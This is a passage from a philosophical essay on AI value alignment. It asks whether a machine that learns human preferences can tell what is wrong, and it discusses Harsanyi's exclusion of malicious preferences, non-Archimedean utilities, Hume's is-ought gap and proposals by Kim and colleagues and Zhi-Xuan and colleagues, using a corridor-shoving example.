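This exclusion gives the answer most people would want, which is probably why people propose it. Sen and Williams object that it rests on a moral judgement, which no purely formal test can replace. For instance, a test that excluded every preference directed against other people's preferences would also exclude Harsanyi's objection to envy, which is itself directed against other people's preferences. Harsanyi admitted in a footnote that he had no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

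The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for them. Heath (1988) argued that applying Harsanyi's theory would probably violate one of its most fundamental principles, and saw disturbing implications for individual liberty. Harsanyi could reply that the sadist remains the judge of his own good, but that other people do not have a duty to provide all of it. This seems to me sound moral reasoning, but no observer could have inferred it from the sadist's behaviour.

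Malice is also hard to tell apart from other motives. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite, in which people pay to make others worse off, from punishing someone who has broken a norm, but in practice the two can look identical. *Understanding Sadism* even treats some acts of vengeance as a form of sadism. If the bystander has just robbed a child, the five onlookers may be cheering because they think a thief is being justly punished. Counting their satisfaction makes the total +1, and excluding it makes the total −4, so the verdict depends on whether the machine classifies their motive as malice or a sense of justice.

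Competition causes a similar problem. A runner who wants to win wants everyone else to lose. Russell's slides list pride alongside envy among the preferences to remove. Resentment, which is on Harsanyi's list, may be the most serious case. An enslaved person who resents a slaveholder has a legitimate complaint, so a machine that removed all resentment would lose some of the best evidence of injustice.

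The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests filtering out human feedback that might encourage spite, but a rater's approval of a harsh reply doesn't show whether the rater is being spiteful or merely fair.

### A total is not a prohibition

Excluding malicious preferences doesn't solve the problem when the people who gain have innocent motives. Suppose the shove clears the way for a thousand commuters, who each gain 0.01 units. Nobody wishes the bystander any harm, but the total is 2 − 6 + 10 = +6. Many people would still say it is wrong to knock someone over to save each person in a crowd a moment.

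Harsanyi's answer was to judge rules rather than single acts. If people may break a promise whenever doing so brings slightly more benefit, nobody can rely on promises. Suppose a rule allowed one shove a day, with a net gain of 6, and a hundred people a day then walked through the corridor nervously, each losing 0.1. Their total loss of 10 would outweigh the gain. Harsanyi concluded that society does best with stable rights, which people may infringe only in very rare and special cases. This comes much closer to a prohibition, but it still depends on the numbers, because the gain would justify the rule if people never learned to be nervous.

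A designer could instead make harm outweigh any amount of time. Mathematicians call such utilities non-Archimedean, meaning that no number of small goods adds up to the large one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for including them in assistance games. These utilities violate continuity, one of the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that a small enough chance of a bad outcome is worth taking for a better one. A machine that ranked avoiding injury absolutely above saving time would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of bruising someone, so it would never go down the corridor.

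Some people can't or won't put a price on harm. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that ranking options on a single scale suits narrow choices such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. When values conflict more deeply, a person may have no settled preference between two options. If a parent refuses to discuss the price of a child's injury, a learner that fits a number to that refusal will produce a value the parent never had.

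### From "is" to "ought"

All these repairs bring in a moral claim from outside the record, and Hume's argument, to which Armstrong and Mindermann compared their own result, explains why. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morality pass from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how they got there. The corridor argument has the same missing step:

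1. A shove costs the bystander 6 units and gains the shover 2.
2. Therefore, people ought not to shove.

Someone could accept the first line and deny the second without contradicting themselves. The argument becomes valid only with a further premise, such as that people ought not to cause losses greater than the gains. Replacing the first line with "almost everyone believes that shoving is wrong" doesn't help, since almost everyone with power in a slave society approved of slavery. (None of this casts doubt on whether harming people is wrong. It concerns what could justify the conclusion.)

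In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) say that many AI designers overlook the gap between what people want and what is wrong. One premise that would bridge it is that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values we observe in people. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because people regularly behave badly, and some societies have condoned slavery and racism. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already raised a similar premise.

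Engineers built a robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians to keep to the right. Kim and colleagues suggest that if it had learned on a crowded New York street, it might have become a "demon wheelchair" that jostled people out of the way. The wheelchair learned to behave politely because someone had chosen polite pedestrians for it to learn from.

They make the same point about the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. Researchers used such answers to estimate how much people value different victims. If a culture valued members of a minority less, cars programmed with its estimates would be less likely to save them. The designers could avoid this by leaving race out of the scenarios, but that would be an ethical decision of their own, and the results would no longer describe the culture accurately.

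### Does the machine need an "ought"?

Russell could reply that he never asked the machine to infer what is wrong from what people want, since he uses "values" to mean only what people prefer. In the passage that Gardels quotes, he calls it a mistake to install moral values in machines, and adds that a machine could get most moral dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe.

This is a good answer for one person and one machine. The designer supplies the "ought" by deciding that the machine should serve people, and the machine needs only facts about what they want. But the answer doesn't cover harm between people, because then the machine has to decide whose wants prevail. Russell himself tells Gardels that your right to life always defeats someone's religious belief that they must kill you, which means the right isn't just another want to be weighed against the rest. He is surely correct,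 but he is making the kind of moral judgement he had hoped to keep out of the machine.

The blog post on Russell's book covers the case where everyone wants something wrong, with factory farming as an example. According to the post, Russell answers that following what everyone wants is still better than letting one programmer impose an ideal, and that the machine will improve as people's views do. That may be sound politics, but it also means the machine has no grounds for objecting before people do.

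*Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if objective moral truths exist, an AI capable of tracking them might arrive at them as it arrives at a mathematical proof, whatever its designers wanted. It would then have learned through reasoning, rather than from human behaviour, that harming people is wrong. This possibility depends on the disputed view that objective moral truths exist.

### Preferences about preferences

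People approve or disapprove of their own wants. In *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, an online discussion of Russell's proposal, one reader complains that learning preferences does nothing about evil, and another answers that we also have preferences about our preferences. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi discusses a drug addict who, like the daily smoker, wants to quit but seldom resists the urge. Harsanyi treats the considered decision to quit as the addict's real preference, especially if the addict has gone to a doctor for help.

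A learner could treat cruelty in the same way. If four of the five onlookers wish they didn't enjoy seeing people hurt, the learner can leave out their pleasure, and the total falls from +1 to −3. Nobody else has to decide that their enjoyment is malicious. This closes part of the gap, because the standard comes from the people whose preferences the learner is judging, and some of the evidence for it is in their behaviour.

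It fails with the fifth onlooker, who is cruel and content to be so. People's higher-order preferences are also not always better than the desires they are about. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and believes that he is doing wrong. A machine that sided with Huck's opinion of himself would help him become the sort of boy who turns Jim in. It could favour Huck's sympathy over his conscience only if it already knew that slavery was wrong.

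### Adding principles

Kim and colleagues conclude that designers must supply moral principles and justify them independently of what people do. The machine would still need observation to apply those principles. "Do not kill", for example, applies to an action only if the action is in fact a killing, and the machine has to learn such facts from experience. In the corridor example, a designer might supply the principle that nobody may injure a person without consent, except to prevent a much greater injury. By watching people, the machine would learn that shoves injure bystanders, that bystanders don't consent to being shoved, and that football players do consent to being tackled.

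This division of labour is plausible and gives behaviour a large role. Its weak point is the source of the principles. Kim and colleagues propose three principles, about whether everyone could act for the same reason, maximising utility, and respecting autonomy. They criticise another method for relying on professional ethicists because ethicists disagree, but ethicists also disagree about these three principles.

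A model also relies heavily on the record of human behaviour when it applies written principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), on training a language model with public input, lists such principles, including one to choose the response that is "less harmful". The principle doesn't define harm, so the model has to use what it learned from human writing to work out that a recipe for poison is more harmful than a recipe for soup.

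Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to replace preferences as the target, but with standards that people agree on. They argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a machine should treat preferences as evidence of these rather than as its ultimate goal. Current training already works this way to some extent. When a company asks raters which of two answers is less harmful, the raters judge the answers by a standard and needn't say which they would enjoy more. The majority can still be wrong if most raters don't notice a particular kind of abuse, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people affected by that abuse.

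They want machines to follow standards that suit their roles and that everyone affected has negotiated or could reasonably accept. A good assistant might talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and might refuse if asked directly to help. One option they mention for sharp disagreements is to give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The number of onlookers then doesn't matter, because no single onlooker has as much at stake as the bystander.

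The proposals give different answers in three versions of the corridor. In each, the shover gains 2 and the bystander loses 6.

| How the machine decides | Five onlookers enjoy it by 1 each | A thousand commuters save 0.01 each | It saves a collapsed stranger from losing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's preferences | Shove | Shove | Shove |
| Add them up without malice | Wait | Shove | Shove |
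| Follow the strongest individual objection | Wait | Wait | Shove |
| Never shove | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The third row probably comes closest to what most people would say, but it would let one person's loss of 7 outweigh a loss of 6 to each of a million others. What people agree to also depends on who takes part. The men who negotiated the United States Constitution in 1787 agreed to protect slavery, and no enslaved person had a vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that fair standards need political conditions in which people can agree freely, and they allow machines to follow norms that people would agree to under such conditions. But somebody has to decide which conditions are fair and who should take part.

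A machine could ask thousands of people about the three cases and find the row that best matches their answers. It would then have a good theory of what those people think is wrong. But it couldn't tell from the answers whether it should act on that theory, or whether it should keep acting on it if the next generation preferred the first row.
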